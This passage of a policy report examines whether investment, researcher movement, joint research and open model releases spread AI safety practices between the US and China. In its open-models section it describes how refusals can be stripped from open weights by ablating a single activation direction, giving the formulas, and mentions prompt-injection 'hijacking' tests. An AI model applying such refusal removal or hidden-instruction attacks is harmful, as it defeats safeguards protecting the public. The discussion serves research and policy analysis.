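American investment in China fell sharply before the outbound investment rule took effect in January 2025. S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) reports that rounds with American venture investors, across all industries, fell from 216 in 2022 to 116 in 2023. Their value fell from $8.26 billion to $3.93 billion, and a single $2 billion round for a clothing company made up more than half of the 2023 total. Technology, media and telecommunications fell more steeply, by roughly four-fifths, from about $3.3 billion, or 40 percent of the 2022 total, to $653 million. In the first three months of 2024 there were only 21 American-backed rounds in all industries, worth $280 million. In one quarter in early 2025, American investors provided less than 2 percent of the $6.9 billion that went into Chinese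 technology start-ups, or under $140 million, according to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025).

American investors left partly because of politics, since they had expected the American rule since Biden's order in August 2023. But Chinese venture capital was shrinking anyway. Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) reports that money raised by Chinese start-ups in 2024 was running more than 82 percent below its 2021 peak, and that Chinese funds had pulled back along with foreign ones. Some of the American investors would have left even if neither government had acted.

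Foreign investors still fund Chinese AI. In the PitchBook data, deals with a foreign investor fell to 3.7 percent of the value of Chinese AI deals in 2023 and recovered to 7.1 percent in 2025. In the first months of 2026 the share was 21.6 percent, but this is based on only about eight deals, so one or two large ones could account for most of it. The figures cover investors from all foreign countries, so they do not show whether American investors returned.

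The timing of American investment in Chinese AI matters more than the total, because investment was largest in the years up to 2021, before developers had frontier safety practices to pass on. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist until 2023. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, a month after Biden's order, and regular testing of models for dangerous abilities developed at around the same time. An American who joined the board of a Chinese face-recognition company in 2018 could not have told it to check before each release whether its models could help people make biological weapons, because nobody did this yet. By the time American developers had such practices, the number of American investors in China had already fallen by about half.

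Little of the money went to generative AI companies. The five venture firms in the House committee's report put just $32 million into them, according to Chief Investment Officer. DeepSeek took no outside money for years, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled nearly the whole company. Fortune (2026) describes a funding round reported in spring 2026, led by a Chinese government chip fund, as DeepSeek's first from outside. Tng and George list a $700 million deal for DeepSeek in August 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Fortune's account, but neither source mentions an American investor. If DeepSeek has picked up any safety practice from the United States, it almost certainly did so without an American shareholder.

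Government money has filled part of the gap. Investors linked to the Chinese government took part in fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. A state fund can press a developer harder than most venture capitalists can, because the company will need the government's goodwill for other things. If Chinese officials required every large model to be tested for dangerous capabilities, state funds could help enforce the requirement. That could make Chinese AI safer, but it would not pass practices between American and Chinese developers, and the two countries' tests could diverge without anyone noticing.

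### What American investors are known to have offered

There is no well-documented case of an American investor or director asking a Chinese AI developer to adopt a safety practice. Published accounts describe other contributions from American investors. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, lists investment expertise, networks and a signal of quality. In her example, an investment from Intel's venture capital arm raised the profile of Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip maker, and a state-backed Chinese fund then invested too. Emily Weinstein, a researcher who has studied these investments, told KrASIA that "Chinese AI companies are going to find the money regardless" and that they value being able to say that a famous company backed them.

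Someone may have made such a request in private. Boards don't publish their discussions, and a founder would have little reason to announce that an American shareholder had changed the company's release plans. Americans have been in a position to ask. Jerry Yang, the American co-founder of Yahoo, joined Alibaba's board in 2014, long before the company released its first Qwen model. But investors often advertise what they do for the companies they own. An investor who had persuaded a Chinese developer to test its models would have had good reason to tell members of Congress, who were attacking such investments in 2023 and 2024. The lack of any such public claim is modest evidence that it seldom or never happened.

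### Whether investors would have pressed for speed instead

Venture investors may have made Chinese developers less careful. A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years, and most of its profit comes from a few companies that grow enormously. Tng and George find that the median time for a Chinese AI company to go public or be sold rose from five or six years in the late 2010s to nearly ten in 2025. A partner who invested in the fund's second or third year may therefore be running out of time, and would not want a two-month delay for testing.

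Investors also bear very little of the risk. If a fund has invested $20 million in a developer whose model helps someone start an epidemic, the fund can lose at most $20 million, and other people bear the rest of the harm. So even an investor who fully understands the danger may prefer an early release.

There is little direct evidence for this in China, however. Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system* says that foreign venture capitalists gave the first generation of large Chinese start-ups "invaluable advice on how to scale up" while the start-ups prepared to list in the United States. Advice on growth is compatible with careful testing, and an investor hoping for a listing has some reason to want such testing, because a scandal just before the listing could ruin the share price. Dyck and his co-authors found that owners pressed for better environmental performance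 after a crisis had shown that it protected the value of their shares. This suggests that investors would favor careful AI testing if an accident showed that it protected their shares too, but no AI accident has yet done so.

The claim that investors pressed for speed is about as poorly documented as the claim that they pressed for safety. But investors had a stronger incentive to press for speed, which is a reason to doubt that American money made Chinese developers safer on balance.

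### Ownership as a reason for caution

A shareholding might help even if no investor mentions safety. Two rivals who each profit from the other's success have less reason to take risks to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race that can be used to check how large this effect could be.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of building a working AI rather than causing a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

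Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors consider what happens when every team knows every other team's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, since its safety level is its chance of success. But if it is too careful, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. If the leader's advantage over the second team is *d*, the second team has to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than *d*.

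If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team succeeds with probability *s* − *d* if it overtakes. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team gets 1 − *e* when that happens. The second team therefore holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader picks the highest safety level that satisfies this, which gives the paper's formula of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

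Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 1. The leader's safety level is then 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the leader tried 0.3, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.1. That would give it a success rate of almost 10 percent, which is better than the zero it gets from losing. If the leader stays at 0.2, the second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions at all, and would gain nothing by doing so.

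### Adding shareholdings to the race

The following extension adds shareholdings, which Armstrong and his co-authors did not include. It assumes that a 5 percent stake is worth 0.05 if the company wins and succeeds, and nothing otherwise. The stake carries no vote, so it changes the owner's incentives but gives it no control. Each company tries to maximise its total value for all its shareholders, plus the value of any stake it holds in its rival. Buying the stake does not change either company's capability or how much it minds losing.

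If the second company owns 5 percent of the leader, it gets 0.05 whenever the leader succeeds, so holding back is now worth a little to it. The leader can therefore be slightly more careful before the second company is tempted to overtake. The limit rises from *d*/*e* to *d*/(*e* − 0.05), which is 0.2 divided by 0.95, or about 0.211. The chance of disaster falls from 80 percent to about 79 percent. For the leader to reach complete safety in this way, the second company would have to own 80 percent of it, a stake so large that the two would hardly be rivals.

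Suppose instead that the leader owns 5 percent of the second company. American capital in Chinese developers runs in this direction, since American companies are ahead. The second company owns none of the leader, so it is as tempted to overtake as it would be if neither owned a share of the other. The leader would gain something if the second company won, but far too little to change its choice. If it raised its safety level to 0.3 and let the second company overtake with a level just under 0.1, its stake would be worth 5 percent of that level, or less than 0.005. Winning at 0.2 is worth 0.2, so the leader keeps its safety level there.

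| Situation | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|
| Lead of 0.2, *e* = 1, no shareholdings | 0.200 |
| The second company owns 5% of the leader | 0.211 |
| The leader owns 5% of the second company | 0.200 |
| No shareholdings, but the lead shrinks to 0.19 | 0.190 |
| No shareholdings, but *e* falls to 0.9 | 0.222 |

The leader's safety depends partly on an assumption about how the second company's founders value winning. If they count only the 95 percent that they still own, overtaking is worth less to them. When *e* is 1, the leader's safety doesn't change, because losing is worth nothing to the founders and any chance of winning is better. When *e* is lower, the leader's safety rises a little, for example from 0.400 to 0.422 when *e* is 0.5.

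The example also favors the argument for ownership by treating American investors and American AI developers as the same player. The American owner of a stake in a Chinese developer is usually a venture fund, and OpenAI does not consider a fund's profits when deciding when to release a model. It would help more if, for example, a Chinese technology company owned part of an American developer. Luong notes that Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies have invested abroad, with the United States among their main destinations, but stakes of a few percent would still have very little effect.

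The last two rows of the table deserve more attention than the shareholdings. If the contacts and skills Treasury worries about narrowed the American lead from 0.2 to 0.19, the leader's safety would fall by almost as much as a 5 percent stake in the helpful direction would raise it. In this model, American investment in Chinese developers could make the race more dangerous even if the investors behaved well.

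A board seat might also add to the danger by spreading information about capabilities. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take the fewest risks when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A director who learns how good a Chinese developer's next model is, and mentions it in California, reduces that ignorance. But when teams don't mind losing very much and risk-taking counts for more than skill, the race can be safer if everyone's capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

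The best argument for keeping ties is that they make each side mind less about losing the race. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that countries could lower hostility, *e*, by building trust, sharing technology or merging their projects. Lowering *e* from 1 to 0.9 improves safety about twice as much as the 5 percent stake does. But sharing technology may also shrink the lead, *d*. If a tie lowers both *e* and *d* by a tenth, the leader's safety level does not change. A tie makes the race safer only if it reduces hostility by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Nobody has measured how shareholdings affect either one.

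The real competition differs from the model in ways that make all of these numbers less reliable. Companies release new models every few months, several can make money at once, and some precautions, such as testing a finished model while engineers work on the next one, take little time. The model also assumes that teams already know how to be careful and only have to choose how careful to be. A Chinese developer that wanted to run a good test for biological-weapons risk would still need someone to teach it how, and a shareholder probably couldn't.

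## Researchers who move, write papers together and meet at conferences

If a shareholder wants a Chinese developer to test for biological-weapons risk, the developer needs someone who knows how to run the test. The most direct way to get that expertise is to hire someone who has it, and investment restrictions do little to prevent that. Visa rules, American investigations of scientists with links to China, and the travel approval that some Chinese AI staff reportedly need are bigger obstacles.

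### How a person carries a practice

A student might take a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in California, then join the team that tests an American company's models for hacking ability. If a developer in Beijing offers her a job three years later, she will know which low scores to distrust, how long to keep trying before concluding that a model can't do something, who at the American company can delay a release, and what evidence persuades them.

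A researcher who changes employers may not take her old company's code or test results with her, and export-control law may restrict some of what she can explain. But she still knows how to tell a weak model from a badly run test, and she has an idea of what is normal. If she has only worked where every new model is tested, she will probably object when her new company wants to skip testing. Her colleagues may come to expect the test too, and a norm can start this way within a company.

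Most AI researchers never work on safety testing, so most returnees have no safety testing practices to bring to a new employer. Someone who joins as an ordinary engineer may also have no say over releases. Returnees from leading American companies usually know something about making models more capable, and the new employer is probably paying for that knowledge.

### Where Chinese AI researchers work

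The best current figures on where AI researchers work are based on authors at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, examined more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors whose papers the conference accepted in 2025. It counted anyone with a first degree from a Chinese university as Chinese in origin.

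| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese in origin | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

The rise in the last row could mean that more researchers are coming home or that fewer are leaving. The difference matters for safety practice because a returnee may bring back an American company's habits, while someone who has studied and worked only in Beijing has none to bring. The Carnegie Endowment thinks more people are staying in China because jobs in Chinese AI have become easier to find and American visas harder to get. If so, the number of researchers who could later return with American experience is shrinking.

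Researchers still move almost entirely from China to the United States. For every author of American origin working in China, about 30 of Chinese origin work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Very few Americans can therefore teach a Chinese team in person, so such teaching depends on Chinese researchers who return from the United States.

Chinese graduates' share of the American research workforce has also risen by four percentage points since 2022. Yet a computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China in the spring of 2026 that it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. These can both be true because an author who published in 2025 may have moved to the United States a decade earlier, so a fall in applications now would take years to show up in conference papers.

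These figures cover research talent in general. Safety testers at companies may publish little, and there seems to be no public count of how many Chinese researchers have worked on American safety teams or how many later returned to China.

### Careers that carried safety ideas

Brian Tse is the clearest known example of someone whose career carried safety ideas into China. He was an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research group that began at Oxford University, and then founded Concordia AI in Beijing. Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and counts how many Chinese developers report safety test results. It therefore helps set out safety practices and gives critics evidence when companies neglect them.

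It is hard to say how much of this Tse owed to Oxford. Researchers in Shanghai could read Western safety frameworks without his help, and might have written a similar one. But someone who knew the people working on these policies in Britain could ask them what the published documents left out.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, traces several other careers that began at GovAI. Jade Leung went from there to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the two bodies that tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Fynn Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western scientists together. Li argues that such networks would survive the loss of any one channel because their members could reach each other through others. That is plausible for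 the few dozen people who already know each other, but less reassuring about the next generation, who would first have to meet.

A ban on investment would not have affected these careers, since none of them depended on an American shareholder in a Chinese company, and private foundations pay for much of the work that connects these people. These careers also spread frameworks and definitions better than testing skill, because people don't learn to run a hacking test at a policy research group.

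Yao Shunyu studied at Tsinghua and Princeton, worked on AI agents at OpenAI, and then returned to China, where he became chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of the country's largest technology companies, in December 2025. His best-known research is on making agents more capable. He may have brought some of OpenAI's testing habits to Tencent, but there is no public evidence that he did.

People can also train at a foreign company's lab without leaving their own country. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the lab led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Closing a lab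 like this would remove far more day-to-day contact than selling a venture fund's shares would. But the lab's known contributions are to capability, so while it shows how well a corporate tie can spread skills, it isn't evidence that such ties spread safety skills.

### Measuring joint research against chance

Joint papers are easier to count than career moves, and co-authors usually explain their methods to each other. But a simple count is misleading, because countries that do more research tend to produce more joint papers even if their researchers are losing interest in working together.

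Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, dealt with this by comparing actual collaboration between countries with random collaboration. From nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, they counted how many each pair of countries wrote together each year. For every year, they then generated 500 random networks in which each country has, on average, its actual number of partner countries and joint papers, but chance determines who works with whom. A pair's average number of joint papers across the 500 networks is the number to expect if neither country favours or avoids the other.

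They measured the gap between the real and expected numbers with a z-score:

z = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the random networks typically differ from their average. A z-score above 2 means two countries work together much more than they would by chance, and a negative score means they work together less than they would by chance.

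A z-score can fall while collaboration grows. Suppose two countries write 200 papers together in one year, when the random networks average 300 with a standard deviation of 250. The z-score is (200 − 300)/250, or −0.4. Years later they write 1,000 papers together in a year, but both have become much more active internationally, and the random networks now average 3,000 with a standard deviation of 2,500. The z-score has fallen to (1,000 − 3,000)/2,500, or −0.8.

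Gallo and his co-authors found that the number of papers researchers in the United States and China wrote together rose steadily, but the expected number rose faster, and the gap widened between 2000 and 2021. The same happened with citations, which show whether researchers in one country use the other's work. Over the last five years of the data, the United States had significant ties (an average z-score above 2) with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other.

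The divergence therefore began more than a decade before the China Initiative (the US Justice Department's 2018–2022 campaign against economic espionage) and more than two decades before the outbound investment rule. The new rules might have widened the gap, but data that end in 2021 can't show whether they did.

Politics may not be the main cause of the earlier gap. Gallo and his co-authors found that most of the largest producers of AI research were drifting apart. Britain, France, Germany and Italy each had strong ties with smaller neighbours but not with each other, though nobody thinks Germany and France are decoupling. Large research communities may find more of the partners they need at home. But Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States over the same period, so size can't fully explain the gap between the United States and China.

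### Domestic growth and political pressure

Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, attributes the falling share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors mainly to growth inside China. Chinese scientists published about 604,000 papers across all fields in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. Papers with only Chinese authors rose from about 464,000 to 1.08 million. By subtraction, papers with foreign co-authors rose from roughly 140,000 to 230,000, even though their share of the total fell from 23 to 18 percent.

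This explains the falling share well, but it doesn't explain the gap that Gallo and his co-authors found. Their baseline starts from papers with authors in more than one country, so adding half a million purely Chinese papers would not change it.

Wagner also looked for signs that security policy had discouraged collaboration. The international share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, physics and similar fields, which have military uses, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If security policy had been the cause, the fields with military uses should have seen the steepest falls. Wagner concludes that scientists kept their most valuable partnerships and gave up the ones that mattered less to their research.

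They may also have changed how they described their work. In a sample of computer science papers with Chinese authors, the word "cryptography" became 63 percent less common between 2014–2017 and 2019–2023, compared with a 6 percent fall worldwide, while "agriculture" became almost 17 times as common. The sample contained only a few thousand papers from each period, so a handful of papers could greatly change how often a rare word appeared. But if scientists are avoiding sensitive terms, that hurts some kinds of safety research, because a test of whether a model can write malware is difficult to describe without mentioning malware, whereas an engineer can present work on drones as work on farming.

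Wagner acknowledges that these data cannot show what caused the changes and do not capture partnerships that people were too nervous to start. The data also combine all foreign countries, so Chinese scientists could have replaced American partners with European ones without changing the totals. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from a different database, told The Wire China that AI collaboration between the United States and China peaked in 2019.

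The best evidence that political pressure harmed research comes from medicine. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, began investigating scientists for undisclosed foreign ties, mostly with China. In a 2024 paper, Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang compared American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. They reported that the first group became less productive relative to the second after the investigations began. Both groups had foreign partners, so a general decline in international research would not explain the difference.

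The NIH study measured research output, not safety practice, and AI companies don't depend on NIH grants, but the study does make similar effects in AI more believable. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". Such a talk breaks no rule, and the speaker could easily answer questions about how to test a model.

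American lawmakers have proposed going much further. In May 2026 Senator Jim Banks and Representative John Moolenaar introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, and Science magazine reported that lawmakers wanted to ban all research collaboration between the two countries. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, argue that restricting access to American science is becoming less effective. They searched 6.7 million Chinese patents for scientific phrases from earlier research papers. Among phrases less than ten years old in 2025, 46 percent first appeared in Chinese research and 12 percent in American research.

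Chen and Esposito also warn that separating the two countries' researchers makes it harder for each country to see what the other is developing. They don't test this claim, and patents are a poor guide to safety practice because companies don't patent decisions to delay a release. But if they are right about both points, a ban on joint research would slow Chinese AI less than it once would have, and would still leave each country knowing less about the other's work.

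### Joint papers on AI safety

American and Chinese researchers have often worked together on AI safety. Bucknall and his co-authors counted safety papers by American researchers and found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors, and kept that position. Most of the American papers had no foreign co-author, so Chinese researchers contributed to only a minority of them.

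The count leaves out 2023 and later because the data were incomplete, so it stops just before developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks and regularly testing for dangerous abilities. Investment had a similar timing problem, since American money peaked before investors had much safety practice to pass on. But people who wrote safety papers together in 2020 already had a subject in common. If one of them later joined a testing team, the other would know whom to ask about that work.

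### NeurIPS in 2026

The dispute over NeurIPS began with a link to the wrong sanctions list. On March 23, 2026, the American foundation that runs the conference published its handbook for authors. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that, according to the handbook, the foundation could not provide services such as peer review and publication to people representing sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a sanctions search tool run by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC).

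The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the tool covers more restrictions than the conference has to follow. It searches several lists at once. One names people and groups, including terrorists and drug traffickers, that Americans can do almost no business with. Another names Chinese military-industrial companies, including Huawei and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. Americans may not buy those companies' shares, but the list does not stop anyone from reviewing their papers. The restriction on buying shares had in effect become a ban on publishing research, apparently without any official intending it.

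On Wednesday the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional body for computer scientists, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or review for it. By Thursday two researchers at Tencent had turned down senior organising roles. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to a listed institution, joined the protest on Thursday, announcing that she would not review papers.

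The organisers apologised on March 27. They blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, replaced the link with one to the narrower list, and said the policy was the same as in earlier years. On the same day, the China Association for Science and Technology announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and stop counting papers from the conference as major achievements when scientists applied for its projects.

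The association did not change its position after the apology. In April, a Chinese scientist who had helped select NeurIPS papers in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his colleagues had decided not to submit any. He said they feared that submitting might look politically incorrect and hurt their careers. Chinese scientific bodies had also asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make their events more competitive.

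It is not yet clear how many Chinese researchers stayed away. NeurIPS (2026) planned to open in Sydney on December 6, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris, and by early December its organisers did not appear to have published a breakdown of papers or registrations by country. Not all Chinese researchers withdrew. Tie-Yan Liu, who spent more than twenty years at Microsoft and now heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was due to speak on December 8. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase, describes him as the first serving scholar at a mainland Chinese institution to give an invited talk at the main venue. But one famous speaker is weak evidence of what thousands of ordinary authors did, and his subject was how AI can learn from industrial experience, not safety.

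Another conference that summer suggests that official disapproval may have less effect than visa refusals. The China Computer Federation had lowered its rating of IJCAI, a large general AI conference, which makes a paper there less useful for promotion. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 percent of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). But when the conference met in Bremen in August, the reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants than the 669 who had registered. Bo An, one of the organisers, said visa officers in Guangzhou had refused many of them.

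A lower rating is milder than a call for a boycott, so Chinese researchers may have reacted more strongly to the NeurIPS dispute. The absences in Bremen still matter for safety practice. The absent researchers' papers were published anyway, and anyone can read them, but the researchers missed the chance to ask a stranger after a talk why an experiment had failed, which few people explain in a paper.

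### Sharing safety research without sharing capability

Most objections to joint safety research are about what else a partner might learn from it. Bucknall and his co-authors break this worry into four risks: the work might

1. make AI more capable everywhere,
2. help a rival catch up or pull ahead,
3. expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid, or
4. give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

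They then judge how serious each risk is in four areas of research.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage for a rival | Exposed secrets | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
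| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a safety framework or a common definition of an AI accident. They rank safest because they mostly record what both countries already know. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

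Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as a developer's claim that it used no more than a certain amount of computation to train a model. A method for checking this need not improve anyone's models. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a country that helped design the method could build in a way to cheat. The paper suggests developing such methods in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

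Evaluations test what a model can do or is likely to do. They are riskier to share because a good test has to bring out a model's full ability, and a developer can use the same methods to build a better product. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. A test for biological or hacking ability may also contain expert knowledge that a government wants to keep secret.

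Infrastructure is the equipment and software that researchers share. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a more powerful model, and a partner might tamper with the cluster. The risk depends heavily on the type of infrastructure. According to the paper, general software for running tests is much less sensitive than shared computers.

Bucknall and his 21 co-authors based these ratings on their own judgement, not on measurements. They rated the risks of cooperating in each area but didn't estimate the benefits, and they say that countries shouldn't necessarily avoid cooperating on evaluations and infrastructure.

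RAND is more cautious and suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation. It gives examples of safety methods that have other uses. Training a model on human ratings can make it politer or more loyal to the Communist Party, depending on who does the rating. A test of hacking ability can also be used to train hacking. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese companies that have trouble buying advanced chips.

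RAND would rather have the two countries discuss how to manage risk, which AI abilities should cause alarm, how to report accidents and how to run a safety institute. The United States might learn more than it teaches on some of these subjects. When RAND wrote in January 2025, all three Chinese AI regulations in force required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials had practical experience with a system Americans were still debating.

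RAND's position depends partly on the value of a short lead. It argues that even if secrecy only delays Chinese researchers, a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The American lead is short enough that a little technical help could shorten it noticeably. But a Chinese developer whose models are only months behind will also need good safety tests within months, and a long delay in teaching those tests would leave dangerous models untested.

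RAND and Bucknall et al. agree that shared procedures are among the safest subjects for US-Chinese cooperation. But contact between researchers adds least there, since anyone can download a safety framework. Working together does teach researchers testing skills, but these are part of evaluations, which both papers describe as riskier.

Some of this skill might spread through work on harmless subjects. Bucknall and his co-authors suggest cooperating on tests of whether models give false or biased answers, which need no secret knowledge. A Chinese researcher who learned from this work how to spot a faulty test could later apply the lesson to biological or hacking tests at home, without an American having explained those tests. An official worried about capability could object for the same reason, because a team that has learned to get a model's best performance on a harmless task can use much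 of that skill on a dangerous one.

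## Open models, shared code and shared safety tests

Both governments favor the open release of AI models and code, at least in principle. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and that a Chinese plan from the same year calls for cross-border open-source communities. China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public. Open release is probably the channel most likely to carry safety practices between the two countries after the others close, but released models and code can convey only some of what makes a developer careful.

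### What a download contains

Some of a model's safety behaviour is stored in its weights, or trained parameters. If a Chinese developer has trained its model to refuse to write malware, a copy running in Texas will refuse too. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its service. GLM-5.2 still refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It also resisted all 31 publicly known "hijacking" attacks that CAISI tried, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent is reading.

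Other trained behaviors also spread with open models. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

A downloaded model doesn't come with the safety work its developer does outside the model. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai described three safeguards for GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. It had systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training affects the weights. A foreign company that downloads the model doesn't get a monitoring team, and it doesn't learn which tests earlier versions failed or what result would have made Z.ai cancel the release.

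Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which requires users to keep a copyright notice but sets no safety conditions. Z.ai also can't take back a model that someone has already downloaded, whereas Anthropic can close the account of a customer who breaks its usage policy.

### How refusals come off

Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals. Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues described a cheap way to do it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). As a model reads a request, it represents the request internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

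*r* = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

They scaled *r* to length 1 and removed that component from every activation *x*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

After this change, the model can no longer represent the difference that triggers a refusal, so it usually answers. The researchers could also make the change permanent by editing the weights. The method worked on 13 open models, including several from Alibaba and 01.AI, and did little damage to their other abilities.

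CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only what a user could achieve by typing prompts. Before releasing a model, a developer can also test what an attacker could do by training it further. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it trained a version of its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and it published the method. A Chinese developer could use the same method, but Z.ai's model card for its next release, *GLM-5.3*, reports no such test and no results on refusals.

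### Did American restrictions push China towards open models?

Cutting one kind of tie between the United States and China may strengthen another. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked at what developers did on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted "forks", copies of a project that developers make to use or change it.

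For each group of projects, they compared the average number of forks (copies) per project in a given week with the number in the week before the event. Around the four events, weekly forks of projects related to large language models rose by 143 per thousand projects among developers they classed as Chinese, and by 12 per thousand among those they classed as American. They also compared language-model projects with other software, in case Chinese developers had become busier on GitHub in general.

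The study inferred location from the hour of the day, counting every fork made in hours 0 to 17 as Chinese and every later one as American. Public GitHub records use Universal Time. If the study did too, its Chinese group also includes the whole European working day, most of India's and the morning in New York. That group covers 18 hours and the American group only six, so if forks were spread evenly over the day and rose by the same percentage everywhere, the Chinese increase would look three times as large. The reported Chinese increase is about twelve times the American one, so the longer window probably can't explain all of it, but some of the extra forks may have come from Europe or India.

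Other events could also have affected the pattern. DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four policy events, and a popular new model leads people to copy code regardless of American policy. Jin and colleagues therefore say only that the pattern is consistent with a response to that policy. All four events concern chips or industrial policy, so the study gives no direct evidence about limits on investment or ownership.

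Its findings about use are more secure. Researchers in the United States and China mentioned Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates. Company researchers in each country used models from both, with a mild preference for their own. Qwen and DeepSeek hardly ever appeared in American patents, though Llama, ChatGPT and Claude often did. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers prefer to leave Chinese models out of official documents. Publication delays may also explain part of the gap, since the US patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing, and DeepSeek became famous only in January 2025.

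So the restrictions did not stop people in either country from building on the other's models. Jin and colleagues did not study safety, though, and most of what developers copy from GitHub has nothing to do with it. Good practices also may not spread with a model. In their data, versions retrained by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the original on reasoning and knowledge tests, so the developer's own safety work may apply to a version that many people no longer use.

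### Safety data and tests that cross the border

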